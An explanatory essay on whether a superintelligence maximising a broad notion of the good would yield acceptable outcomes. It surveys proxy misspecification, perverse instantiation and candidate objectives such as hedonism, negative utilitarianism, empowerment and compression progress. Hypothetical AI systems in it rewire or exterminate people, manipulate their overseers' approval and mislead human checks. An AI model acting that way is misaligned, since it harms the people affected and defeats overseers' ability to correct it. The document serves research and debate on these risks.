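# Would a superintelligence that maximised a broad notion of the good produce acceptable outcomes?

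## The question, the argument and the terms

Value specification is the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people care about closely enough that the system can safely maximise it. The usual example of failure is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligent system whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

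Most people would agree that this would be a bad outcome, because the goal is so plainly alien. It is harder to see what could go missing if the designers had told the system to maximise "the good", "value" or "what is best for humanity", because an objective that broad includes happiness, freedom, beauty and anything else worth having. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a well-meaning team that made a mistake in the goal might end up with a "false utopia", a state of affairs that we might now think desirable but from which things essential to human flourishing have vanished for good. Whether people would find the resulting world acceptable depends a good deal on what "maximise" and "acceptable" mean.

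### Objectives, proxies and maximisers

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses much the same definition. The ability to find and carry out plans is the part that matters most for the argument. Since an executive order of September 2026, "superintelligence" has also been the official American term for AI of any kind, which has confused federal agencies (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That broader sense has no bearing on the problem.

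An objective is the function by which a system scores outcomes. Economists would call it a utility function, and machine-learning researchers would call it a reward function. A maximiser is a system that picks the plan with the highest expected score on its objective. In the notation of Marklund and colleagues, a plan π leads to each outcome o with probability ρ(o | π), and the objective assigns that outcome a score r(o). The maximiser picks the plan with the largest sum of ρ(o | π) × r(o) over all outcomes. Nothing else about the plan affects the choice, including how strange it would look to the people who wrote the objective. Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it is controversial whether real AI systems will behave like this, but sets the dispute aside. The maximiser is an idealisation, and some proposals for avoiding bad outcomes involve building a system that is not a maximiser.

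True value is how good an outcome is by the standard we care about, whatever that standard turns out to be. A proxy is an objective that stands in for true value and matches it only approximately. Neth's everyday examples are measuring test scores when we care about education and counting steps when we care about health. A system with the broad objective of maximising the good still needs some internal mechanism to turn descriptions of outcomes into numbers. That mechanism is also a proxy unless its numbers agree with true value everywhere.

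*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show that even a small disagreement can do damage. Two trains are approaching a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight on, because a needless turn causes delay and the trains collide if both turn.

| Outcome | True value | Proxy |
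|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is exactly right about three of the four outcomes. An inspector who checked one outcome at random would miss the error three times out of four, but the maximiser always chooses the outcome that the proxy gets wrong, because it has the highest score.

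Cross and colleagues also model what happens as an optimiser approaches the maximum. One of their example optimisers multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by e^(k × proxy score), where k stands for optimising power, and then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. If all four outcomes start equally likely, expected true value is 0.5 at k = 0. At k = 10 the crash has a probability of about 70 percent and expected true value has dropped to 0.26. At k = 50 expected true value is below 0.01. Over the same range the expected proxy score climbs from 0.75 to almost 1, so somebody who watched only the proxy would see only improvement. "Optimisation pressure" is the general term for how hard and how widely a system searches for a higher score, which k measures in this model.

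### Three standards for the result

At a minimum, an acceptable outcome must not be catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two baselines. One is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. The other, much lower, is the expected value of deploying a highly capable system that optimises a goal unrelated to human preferences. Their threshold for catastrophe lies between the two, so an outcome could be a good deal worse than the present world without counting as catastrophic.

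At the other end, *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, defines a near-best future as one with at least 90 percent of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has 90 percent of its value if getting that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 10 percent chance of near-term extinction.

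An acceptable outcome is one that informed people today would judge good. This standard is higher than avoiding catastrophe and normally much lower than achieving a near-best outcome. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one, with war over and nature restored. Most people would surely accept that, yet on some moral views it falls far short of near-best. If value adds up across lives, for instance, a future spread over a galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one confined to our solar system, in which case the common-sense utopia would miss nearly all the possible value just because it is small.

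So a future can contain a tiny fraction of the achievable value and still be an excellent place to live. Arguments that a maximiser would lose most of the future's value are easy to mistake for arguments that the result would be horrible, even though the first outcome can be far better than the second.

### The pessimistic argument

The case for expecting a bad result, even from a broad objective, has three premises.

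1. The system selects the top-scoring outcome from a vast space of possible outcomes.
2. Any objective we can give it differs from true value somewhere in that space.
3. At the top of the scale, those differences decide most of the value.

Therefore the outcome that the system selects has little true value.

Premise 1 is true of a maximiser by definition, provided that the system is powerful enough to bring about the outcome it chooses. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rivals and could bring about almost any outcome, whoever tried to stop it. If several systems of similar strength limited one another, or if people could still intervene, the premise would fail as stated. There is less doubt that the space of outcomes is vast. Two railway switches have four possible combined settings, and twenty have more than a million. No one can inspect every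 possible arrangement of the world.

Premise 2 used to rest on the difficulty of writing things down in code. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked readers to imagine a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, and defining it through other human concepts does not help, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. This difficulty is less relevant now that developers commonly fit a neural network to a large set of human choices between alternatives and use the network to supply the scores. The remaining support for the premise is that those choices come from cases people have seen and can judge, whereas the maximiser searches all cases. Read literally, premise 2 claims only that the objective differs from true value *somewhere*, which is so weak a claim that it is close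 to certain but proves rather little.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. Small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. Suppose that the proxy never differs from true value by more than ε. The outcome that the maximiser picks is then worth at least its proxy score minus ε. That score is at least as high as the proxy score of the truly best outcome, which is at most ε below that outcome's true value. The maximiser therefore loses at most 2ε. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, errors of up to 0.05 would still leave a result worth at least 0.9, which is near-best.

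The pessimistic conclusion therefore follows only if the proxy is badly wrong about at least some outcomes and its errors rank a poor outcome highest. Large errors alone are not enough. If the proxy in the railway example had scored the crash at 0.5 instead of 1.0, it would still have been badly wrong about the crash, but the maximiser would have sent both trains safely straight on.

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* presents an argument for expecting harmful errors, though without endorsing it outright. Over a restricted range of familiar cases, a slightly wrong objective and true value rise and fall together. Extreme optimisation searches much harder over a much larger space, where that correlation breaks down. A maximal score on the wrong objective then gives no information about true value, so the best guess is that the outcome is worth as much as a random arrangement of matter, which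 is about nothing. People who accept this reasoning usually accept value fragility, the claim that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values yields a future of little true value.

Carlsmith warns that the reasoning is not conclusive, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. The formal work has a similar gap. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist under a range of conditions, including some in which the proxy passes very demanding tests, but they say explicitly that they prove only existence. Their worst cases, like the table above, are contrived to put the error exactly where it does most harm. In an informal companion piece, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, they grant that a proxy close to true value everywhere would rule out the worst outcomes. They doubt that anyone could guarantee this, because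 one very local change to the proxy can create a large gap between it and true value.

Premise 3 is also ambiguous about how much optimisation is dangerous. The forum post *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes a weaker reading, that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimisation, from a stronger one, that a single amount is dangerous for every misspecified goal. The difference matters to a designer who has a fairly good objective, because under the weaker reading that objective could become dangerous only at a level of optimisation that no system will ever reach.

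### Intelligence, goals and the right objective

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a system's intelligence places almost no restriction, in principle, on what its final goal can be, a claim Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a system can use that skill for any end, including calculating digits of pi endlessly. The thesis answers a natural objection to the idea of perverse instantiation, in which an outcome satisfies an objective as stated but in a way that the people who set it would reject. Such outcomes look stupid to a human observer, and the objection is that a system clever enough to remake the world would notice that nobody wanted, for example, a train crash. The system's intelligence would let it notice this, but it would care what people wanted only if that were part of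 its goal.

The thesis is weaker than many of its uses suggest. Bostrom explains in a footnote that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare is as possible as one devoted to calculating pi, though he thought the second would probably be easier to build. The thesis therefore denies that intelligence guarantees good goals, but does not show how likely good goals are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the further question of whether training would instil the intended objective at all separately from the choice of a wrong objective.

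Suppose, finally, that premise 2 is false and the system maximises true value itself. People might still recoil from the result. Forethought considers a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. If conscious experience is all that matters for wellbeing, that future could be near-best, and a world of friendship, striving and discovery would be a tremendous waste of resources by comparison. Many people today would reject that future anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the idea of value fragility, thinks a universe that replays one optimal experience for ever has lost its value, but Carlsmith reports that a decent number of people, including several of his friends, hold values on which such repetition is fine. If those friends are right about value, a maximiser with the correct objective could produce a near-best outcome that is not acceptable,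 even though acceptability is supposedly the lower standard.

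## Candidate definitions of the good and what a maximiser would do with each

One way to test a definition of the good is to imagine an irresistible power that enforces it everywhere. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) do this in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when humanity must give it a consistent set of moral principles. The genie will then enforce those principles throughout the universe until the end of time, and nobody will be able to amend them. If humanity has nothing ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what its owner tells it, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

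The genie is dangerous because it combines superpower with literalness. Superpower means it can reshape the world by unexpected methods, including ones people would never think to rule out. Literalness means it acts only on the precise specification, without using common sense to fill the gaps as a human helper would. Either property is fairly harmless alone. If the goal were to make people smile, a literal but weak system would probably tell jokes because it could do little else, and a powerful system with common sense would tell better jokes.

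Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation, which the philosopher John Danaher reviews in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, show how the two properties combine. Programmers ask an AI to make people smile, expecting it to be funny, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If they forbid direct interference with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI given the goal "make us happy" puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Danaher adds that some critics, including Richard Loosemore, think the worry that an AI would take goals literally assumes a style of AI that developers need not adopt.

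A method is perverse if the people who set the goal would reject it. An unforeseen method need not be perverse, since people build capable systems partly to get methods they would not have found themselves. By this test, some of the outcomes below are perverse instantiations, while others are faithful applications of a theory.

### Pleasure, suffering and desire

Hedonistic utilitarianism defines the value of an outcome as total pleasure minus total pain across all minds. Muehlhauser and Helm predict that a maximiser of this value would fill the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience there is. Such matter, arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources, is often called hedonium.

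With a fixed stock of matter and energy, total pleasure is the size of the stock multiplied by the pleasure each unit yields. Legs, memories, weather and neighbours all use resources, so the maximiser keeps them only if they raise the yield. Variety also disappears, because no other arrangement yields more than the best one. Present people contribute very little to the total. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, more than a million billion times the current human population.

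What the system would do depends on how the programmers define pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm cite neuroscientists who think that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations. If the programmers told the system to maximise that gloss in human brains, it could rebuild our brains to apply as much gloss as possible to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground. If they counted any reward signal in any machine as pleasure, the system could build trillions of tiny programs that each increase a number as far as possible. Hedonism implies that the system should make hedonium, but a convinced hedonist would object to these programs as strongly as anyone, since they may feel no pleasure.

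Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. An outcome's score is minus the total suffering in it, so a world with nobody in it scores zero, the highest possible score. A paradise of ten billion people in which one person has a headache scores lower. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that, under this theory, a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly ought to use it. Muehlhauser and Helm cite Smart and expect that a machine whose goal is to minimise human suffering would likewise destroy the human race. If the objective covered animals too, the machine would have to end animal life and stop it from evolving again.

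Thomas Metzinger's 2017 essay on "benevolent artificial anti-natalism" describes a similar outcome. Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new beings into existence. Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that understands human minds better than we do and sincerely wants what is best for us. It concludes that conscious life contains more suffering than joy, that nobody can suffer from not existing, and that people fail to see this because evolution has biased them towards existing. Out of compassion, it decides to bring human life to a peaceful end. Unlike Smart's ruler, who acts on a theory that most people reject, Metzinger's machine starts from ordinary benevolence and chooses extinction mainly because of its beliefs about how life feels. A kinder-sounding objective would therefore not be enough to rule out this outcome.

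Desire theories define the good as people getting what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm use the strict version, in which a desire is satisfied only if the thing wanted really happens. Deceiving people into believing they got what they wanted therefore doesn't count, but the system can still change what they want. Rewiring brains may take considerably fewer resources than building and running a planet-wide utopia that satisfies everyone's existing desires.

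Rewiring scores higher for two further reasons. One person's preferences often contradict each other, so no possible world satisfies them all. Different people also want things that only one of them can have, such as winning the same race. A population rewired to want only to lie quietly on the ground has neither problem and gets everything it wants.

### A weighted list of goods

Most people believe in more than one good. The philosopher William Frankena's list includes life, health, happiness, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and adventure. Arbital's *Complexity of value* explains why a powerful system that maximised only happiness could not be expected to bring about the rest. People who want to be happy usually also seek freedom, which is one means to happiness, but the system would look for better means. A large number of brains set to maximum happiness would contain more happiness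 than a free society.

The alternative is to write every good into the objective and give each a weight:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A plain weighted sum multiplies the amount of each good by its weight and adds the results. A maximiser of this sum puts all its resources into whichever good adds the most to the total per unit of resources. Suppose that happiness and friendship each have a weight of 1, and that a unit of resources produces either 1 unit of happiness or 0.8 units of friendship. With 100 units of resources, an even split scores 50 + 40 = 90, while putting everything into happiness scores 100. The maximiser therefore produces no friendship, even though its designers thought friendship was just as important as happiness.

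Designers can fix this by building in diminishing returns. If they replace each amount x with its logarithm, the score falls without limit as any good approaches zero, and the best plan allocates resources to each good in proportion to its weight. In the example, the maximiser now splits its resources evenly. This improves on any theory with a single good. However, the system will still supply each good in whatever form uses the fewest resources while meeting the definition, so a list of twenty goods needs twenty definitions that can withstand optimisation. Bostrom thought that justice, freedom, democracy and ecological balance would raise issues similar to those raised by happiness.

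### Compression progress

Some researchers have looked for an objective that does not require anyone to choose between goods. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that data become interesting to an observer when the observer learns to compress them better. Compression progress is the number of bits the improvement saves. For instance, an astronomer who discovers a law of motion can replace long tables of planetary positions with a short formula. Schmidhuber thinks this principle explains essential aspects of curiosity, art, music and jokes.

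According to the article *Unforeseen maximum*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed at the 2009 Singularity Summit that the best and most moral objective for an AI was gains in compression, which he expected to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the system would gain more compression by building a device that encrypts highly regular data and then reveals the key.

To see why this scores so well, suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the stream looks random and takes about a million bits to store. Once the system has the key, it can replace the stream with the key and a short description of what was encrypted, perhaps a few hundred bits in all. This saves nearly a million bits at once, and the system can do it again with a new key for as long as the device runs, which saves bits faster than any scientific discovery could.

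Schmidhuber was probably right that art and science would score highest among the activities he had in mind, but he mistook the best option he could think of for the best one available. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, likewise warns that not everything that counts as interesting by this definition interests people. The idea is still used for a more modest purpose. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study it as a way for self-improving systems to identify tasks and data that promise further progress. Choosing a poor task wastes some effort, which is a much smaller problem than maximising a poor definition of the good.

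### Empowerment

Another way to stay neutral is to leave the choice of ends to people and maximise what they are able to do. The standard measure is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines it for a single agent as the channel capacity between the agent's actions and the future state of the world:

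E = max I(A; S)

A stands for a sequence of actions and S for the resulting state. I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. A person with a working light switch has 1 bit of empowerment over the light. If someone disconnects the switch, the person has 0 bits. If the switch does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, the person has about 0.53 bits.

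A system that maximised human empowerment would avoid some of the outcomes above. Dead people cannot act, and permanently paralysed people have no influence on the future, so both would have zero empowerment. But the measure doesn't account for what people want. If the system rewired someone's brain so that they never wanted to get up, they would still count as empowered if their legs worked.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a maximiser of empowerment can choose to give a person no help with their goals. In the paper's example, a person has one of four goals, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work for the next three steps. The first set is seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so three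 steps allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, and the empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. The second set lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. The robot therefore provides the switches and blocks all four goals. With more switches or more time, the gap grows without limit.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider rewarding the robot for how much the course of events reveals about the person's goal. The switches then score zero, but controls that deliver the wrong goal every time reveal as much as controls that work. In an example with two goals, both sets of controls score 0.9 bits, yet the person succeeds 90 percent of the time with the working set and never with the other. They conclude that only a measure of whether people would attain their goals gives a positive guarantee, and they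 do not claim that any of the three measures would be a safe objective by itself.

Experiments have found a different failure when more than one person is present. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each assistant learned to increase one user's influence over the state of the grid three steps later, measured by the mutual information under the user's actual behaviour. A second person, the bystander, also had places to reach, but the assistant's objective left the bystander out. For comparison, other assistants learned to infer the user's goal and act on it. The table shows how often, across 100 layouts per row, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

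| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an empowerment maximiser pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant had no reason to let them out. More powerful assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. They explain the low figure in the last row by noting that the empowerment calculation already assumed a randomly moving bystander, so freezing gained the assistant little.

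The worlds were tiny and the assistants weak, so we can't infer from these percentages how often a superintelligence would do the same. But the results do show that an assistant pursuing an objective that sounds like respect for freedom can take freedom from anyone the objective leaves out. Yang and colleagues then added the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the objective. Of the 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result.

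Two changes could repair the measure. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future an agent seeks to control. Leaving the seven useless switches out of the sensor would remove their nine bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) replaces empowerment with a measure of power that allows for people's limited rationality and aggregates fairly across people and over time. Both changes help, but they require somebody to decide which outcomes matter or what is fair, and a neutral objective was attractive largely because it avoided such decisions.

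### Agreement in ordinary cases and opposite extremes

Hedonists, negative utilitarians and desire theorists agree about most practical questions, such as whether to cure a painful disease. But maximising the good as each theory defines it leads to futures as different as a universe full of bliss and a universe with nobody in it.

Scott Alexander's 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* explains this by the same effect that Carlsmith describes for slightly wrong objectives, in which correlated things diverge at the extremes. People with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip in a large crowd probably does not have the strongest arms. Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the map, so the choice of line matters only once the shared track ends.

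The comparison with grip strength understates how far moral theories can diverge. The person with the strongest grip will still have quite strong arms, so when correlated measures diverge at the top, we might lose only the difference between the best outcome and a very good one. Moral theories diverge much further because a maximiser can change things that ordinary choices don't affect, above all how many minds exist and what kind. An example is a population of 100 people who each have 10 units of pleasure and 2 of suffering.

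| Outcome | Pleasure minus suffering | Minus suffering only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 800 | −200 |
| A cure halves everyone's suffering | 900 | −100 |
| Everyone dies painlessly | 0 | 0 |
| A billion new minds appear, each with 100 pleasure and 1 suffering | 99,000,000,800 | −1,000,000,200 |

The cure is worth exactly 100 points on both theories. Painless death is the worst outcome in the table on the first theory and the best on the second, and the reverse is true of the billion new minds. A designer who checked an objective only against medical decisions like the cure could not tell which theory it contained.

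Sotala and Gloor describe a real moral disagreement about whether happiness can make up for suffering. Nearly everyone who cares about suffering wants to avoid futures that contain a great deal of it. Classical utilitarians might accept astronomical numbers of miserable lives if creating even more happy ones made this unavoidable. Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering on the level of torture. This disagreement has little effect on most decisions people face today, but it would be decisive for a system that could settle other galaxies.

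### Whether more careful versions escape

A defender of any of these theories could object that the superintelligence is given an oversimplified version of it. Serious hedonists and desire theorists add conditions, and few of them advocate stimulating people's brains with electrodes. Muehlhauser and Helm partly concede this. They say they cannot show that every moral theory would produce unwanted results, and they leave rule utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and many others for readers to test. They favour a theory based on what people would want under better conditions, such as with fuller information. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the added conditions change which outcomes a theory ranks highest.

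Forbidding particular methods does little. *Unforeseen maximum* explains that if you penalise a bad optimum, the next-highest option will often be similar and still bad. This happened when Bostrom's imaginary programmers put facial muscles off limits. A general rule such as "do not harm humans" covers more cases, but it needs a definition of harm. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that defining harm as pain in the nervous system raises the same difficulties as defining pleasure.

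A desire theorist can do better by counting only the desires that people have today. New desires then don't count, so the maximiser gains nothing by rewiring anyone, and the outcome with everyone lying on the ground no longer scores highest. But contradictory and competing desires remain, so the objective still needs a rule for settling them. It also gives no direct weight to the wishes of people born later, or to a change of mind by someone who has learned better.

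Similarly, a negative utilitarian could add the principle, which Sotala and Gloor describe, that it is bad to kill people against their wishes but not bad in itself if people never come into existence. A strict enough version would rule out Smart's weapon, but the system could still eliminate suffering by preventing all future births or by persuading people to wish for death. A ban on influencing people's wishes would prevent such persuasion, but it would be hard to state because almost anything a superintelligence did would influence what people want.

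Some of the most promising conditions count a thing as good only in the right surroundings. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether a paperclip still counts if it is only 20 nanometres long, or if nobody could ever use it because the system is turning all the paper and people into paperclips. If only clips with a reasonable chance of being useful count, the maximiser has to leave some paper and some people to use them, which makes it considerably less threatening. Similarly, if the objective counts only the pleasure that people take in real friendships, the system cannot meet it by running isolated minds that repeat the same experience. A strict hedonist has to reject this condition, because hedonism holds that pleasure is equally good whatever causes it. Anyone who accepts it has moved to a theory with several goods, and the system will look for whatever qualifies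 as a friend while using the fewest resources.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, proposed a condition meant to leave no loophole. The AI should make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The commenter argued that any perverse way of doing this would itself stop the world from going on as usual, and that a system unable to understand the condition could not understand "ten paperclips" either. The second claim is doubtful, because ten paperclips are much easier to define than the usual course of the world. The condition is still persuasive as a limit on a small task. It does not work for a broad objective, because people who ask a system to maximise the good do not want the world to go on as usual. They want the system to end diseases and poverty, and they would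 have to specify which changes are good in order to write exceptions that allow this.

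## Whether a system that understands the good would pursue it

If the system could work out for itself which changes are good, nobody would have to list them. A superintelligence would presumably understand people well enough to know that someone who asks for happiness does not mean electrodes in the brain. Some critics therefore think perverse instantiation is a confused idea, because it would require a superintelligence to misunderstand a simple request.

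Loosemore (2014) makes this objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He criticises a story in which a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He writes that we would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet we are expected to call the machine superintelligent. He also quotes Bill Hibbard's 2006 reply to a similar story by Yudkowsky, in which an AI trained to value smiling faces fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

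### Knowing what people meant

Yudkowsky replied that a system's code is what makes it choose one plan over another. He said his critics imagine a ghost in the machine, an agent with its own good sense that reads the code as instructions and corrects the programmer's mistakes, but there is no such agent. Suppose a neural network scores the plans, having learned to recognise happiness from a million pictures. The simplest rule that separates the happy pictures from the rest may well count a microscopic smiley face as happy, even though none appeared in the training pictures.

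The system can know that its programmers would be appalled. But its score depends only on the smiling shapes, so this knowledge affects its choice only by helping it predict that the programmers may try to interfere.

Loosemore has a stronger argument about a possible safeguard. Programmers could add code that checks the system's motives against their stated intentions. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea, but warned that a system told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore asks why a system that must consult people before acting would rewire them first. The answer depends on how the programmers build the check. If the system is scored partly on their satisfaction, it has every reason to manipulate that satisfaction. If it cannot act on any plan until a person approves it, Loosemore is right, because rewiring people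 would also need approval. Even then, the check would not make the system's goals match people's, and it would fail if the system could describe its plans misleadingly.

He also accuses his opponents of assuming a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that a real AI would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short, so it should doubt its own reasoning when its programmers protest. He expects it to detect the contradiction in its design and modify itself to be safe. This is a good reply if the system has made an error of fact. But the system that puts people in jars may be correct that its plan scores highest. The protest is evidence of what the programmers wanted, and the system will act on that evidence only if its objective refers to what they wanted.

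A reader discussing Loosemore's paper on the forum LessWrong added that the jars and smiley faces are only examples. Designers could probably guard against any one of them, but they couldn't anticipate every way the system could fail.

### Learning a goal by reasoning about it

In his reply, Yudkowsky assumes that the goal is already in place and that reasoning only serves it. Petersen argues this cannot be true of a complex goal. Programmers cannot write such a goal out in full, so the system has to learn it. He thinks learning a final goal is much the same as reasoning about it, and ethics could enter through that reasoning.

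He first has to deal with a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma. If a system changes its final goal for a reason, the reason must come from some further standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the system has learned nothing. Yet people do seem to learn final goals. When Scrooge comes to value cheer over cash, we think that his values have changed and that he is better for it.

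Petersen's solution is that people start with vague goals, such as happiness, and fill in the details by looking for coherence among their goals, their beliefs and the available means. Coherence is substantive enough to guide the search but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a goal that both required and prohibited paperclips below a certain size would need revising, as would a goal of making paperclips from a material that does not exist.

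The argument then moves from coherence to ethics in several steps.

1. A coherent plan needs the cooperation of one's future selves. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a bit on the anaesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. She would have to hire thugs to drag her future self to the hospital.
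2. Software can copy itself, merge and swap memories, so an AI would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that shares its goals. What matters is a continuing thread of purpose.
3. The thread also runs backwards. The system would see that its human designers aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own. Finding out what they wanted would be highly relevant to finding out what it wants, and perhaps the same thing.
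4. A designer might be malicious, but designers too inherit goals from other people. With no sharp lines anywhere, the system would look for coherence among everybody's goals, which looks very much like ethical reasoning.

The third step is the weakest. A system has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will then help to achieve them, but it has no matching reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Evolution gave people a liking for sex because it led to reproduction, and people who know this can use contraception without being incoherent. Petersen could answer that people already have goals of their own, whereas his system is still working out what its goal is and needs evidence from somewhere. That is fair, but the result then depends on whether the system treats its designers' intentions as evidence about its own goal, which coherence alone does not require. Petersen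 himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

Modern training methods could also give a system a complicated goal that nobody wrote down and that it never reasoned its way to, because training adjusts the neural network's weights from outside. Petersen suggests that balancing many reward signals is itself a form of coherence reasoning. Perhaps it is, but if the training process does the balancing, the finished system might not be open to argument about the resulting goal.

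He gives his conclusion a probability of about 30 percent, because the argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. Six independent claims, each 82 percent likely, would have about a 30 percent chance of all being true. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers specified a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly, the system would have nothing to fill in, and we would still be in serious trouble. The argument therefore supports a broad objective more than a narrow one, because "the good" leaves almost everything to be filled in. A designer would lose this advantage by replacing "the good" with something exact, such as a formula for pleasure.

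### Whether the danger requires more than skill at reaching goals

In a 2021 paper, Müller and Cannon made a similar objection to the case for AI risk, arguing that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. A superintelligence beyond human control would have general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. A system with general intelligence would consider whether its goal was worth pursuing.

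Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the risk argument requires only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. But to compare making paperclips with another goal, such as preserving ecosystems, it needs a criterion for which is better. Its criterion is the number of paperclips, and switching to ecosystems would normally produce fewer. It would therefore keep its goal however long it reflected.

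Häggström allows for exceptions, but they do not help the critics much. In one, a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The stronger AI offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips instead if the captive changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The captive agrees because the deal will leave more paperclips in existence.

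Müller and Cannon also imagined a superintelligence that wants only to win at the board game Go. They asked why it should be able to think that killing everyone would improve its chances but not that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström answers that it can consider both thoughts. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the second thought is false, and an intelligent system avoids believing false things. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world", the system can see that the thought is true and still not care, because it wants only to win at Go.

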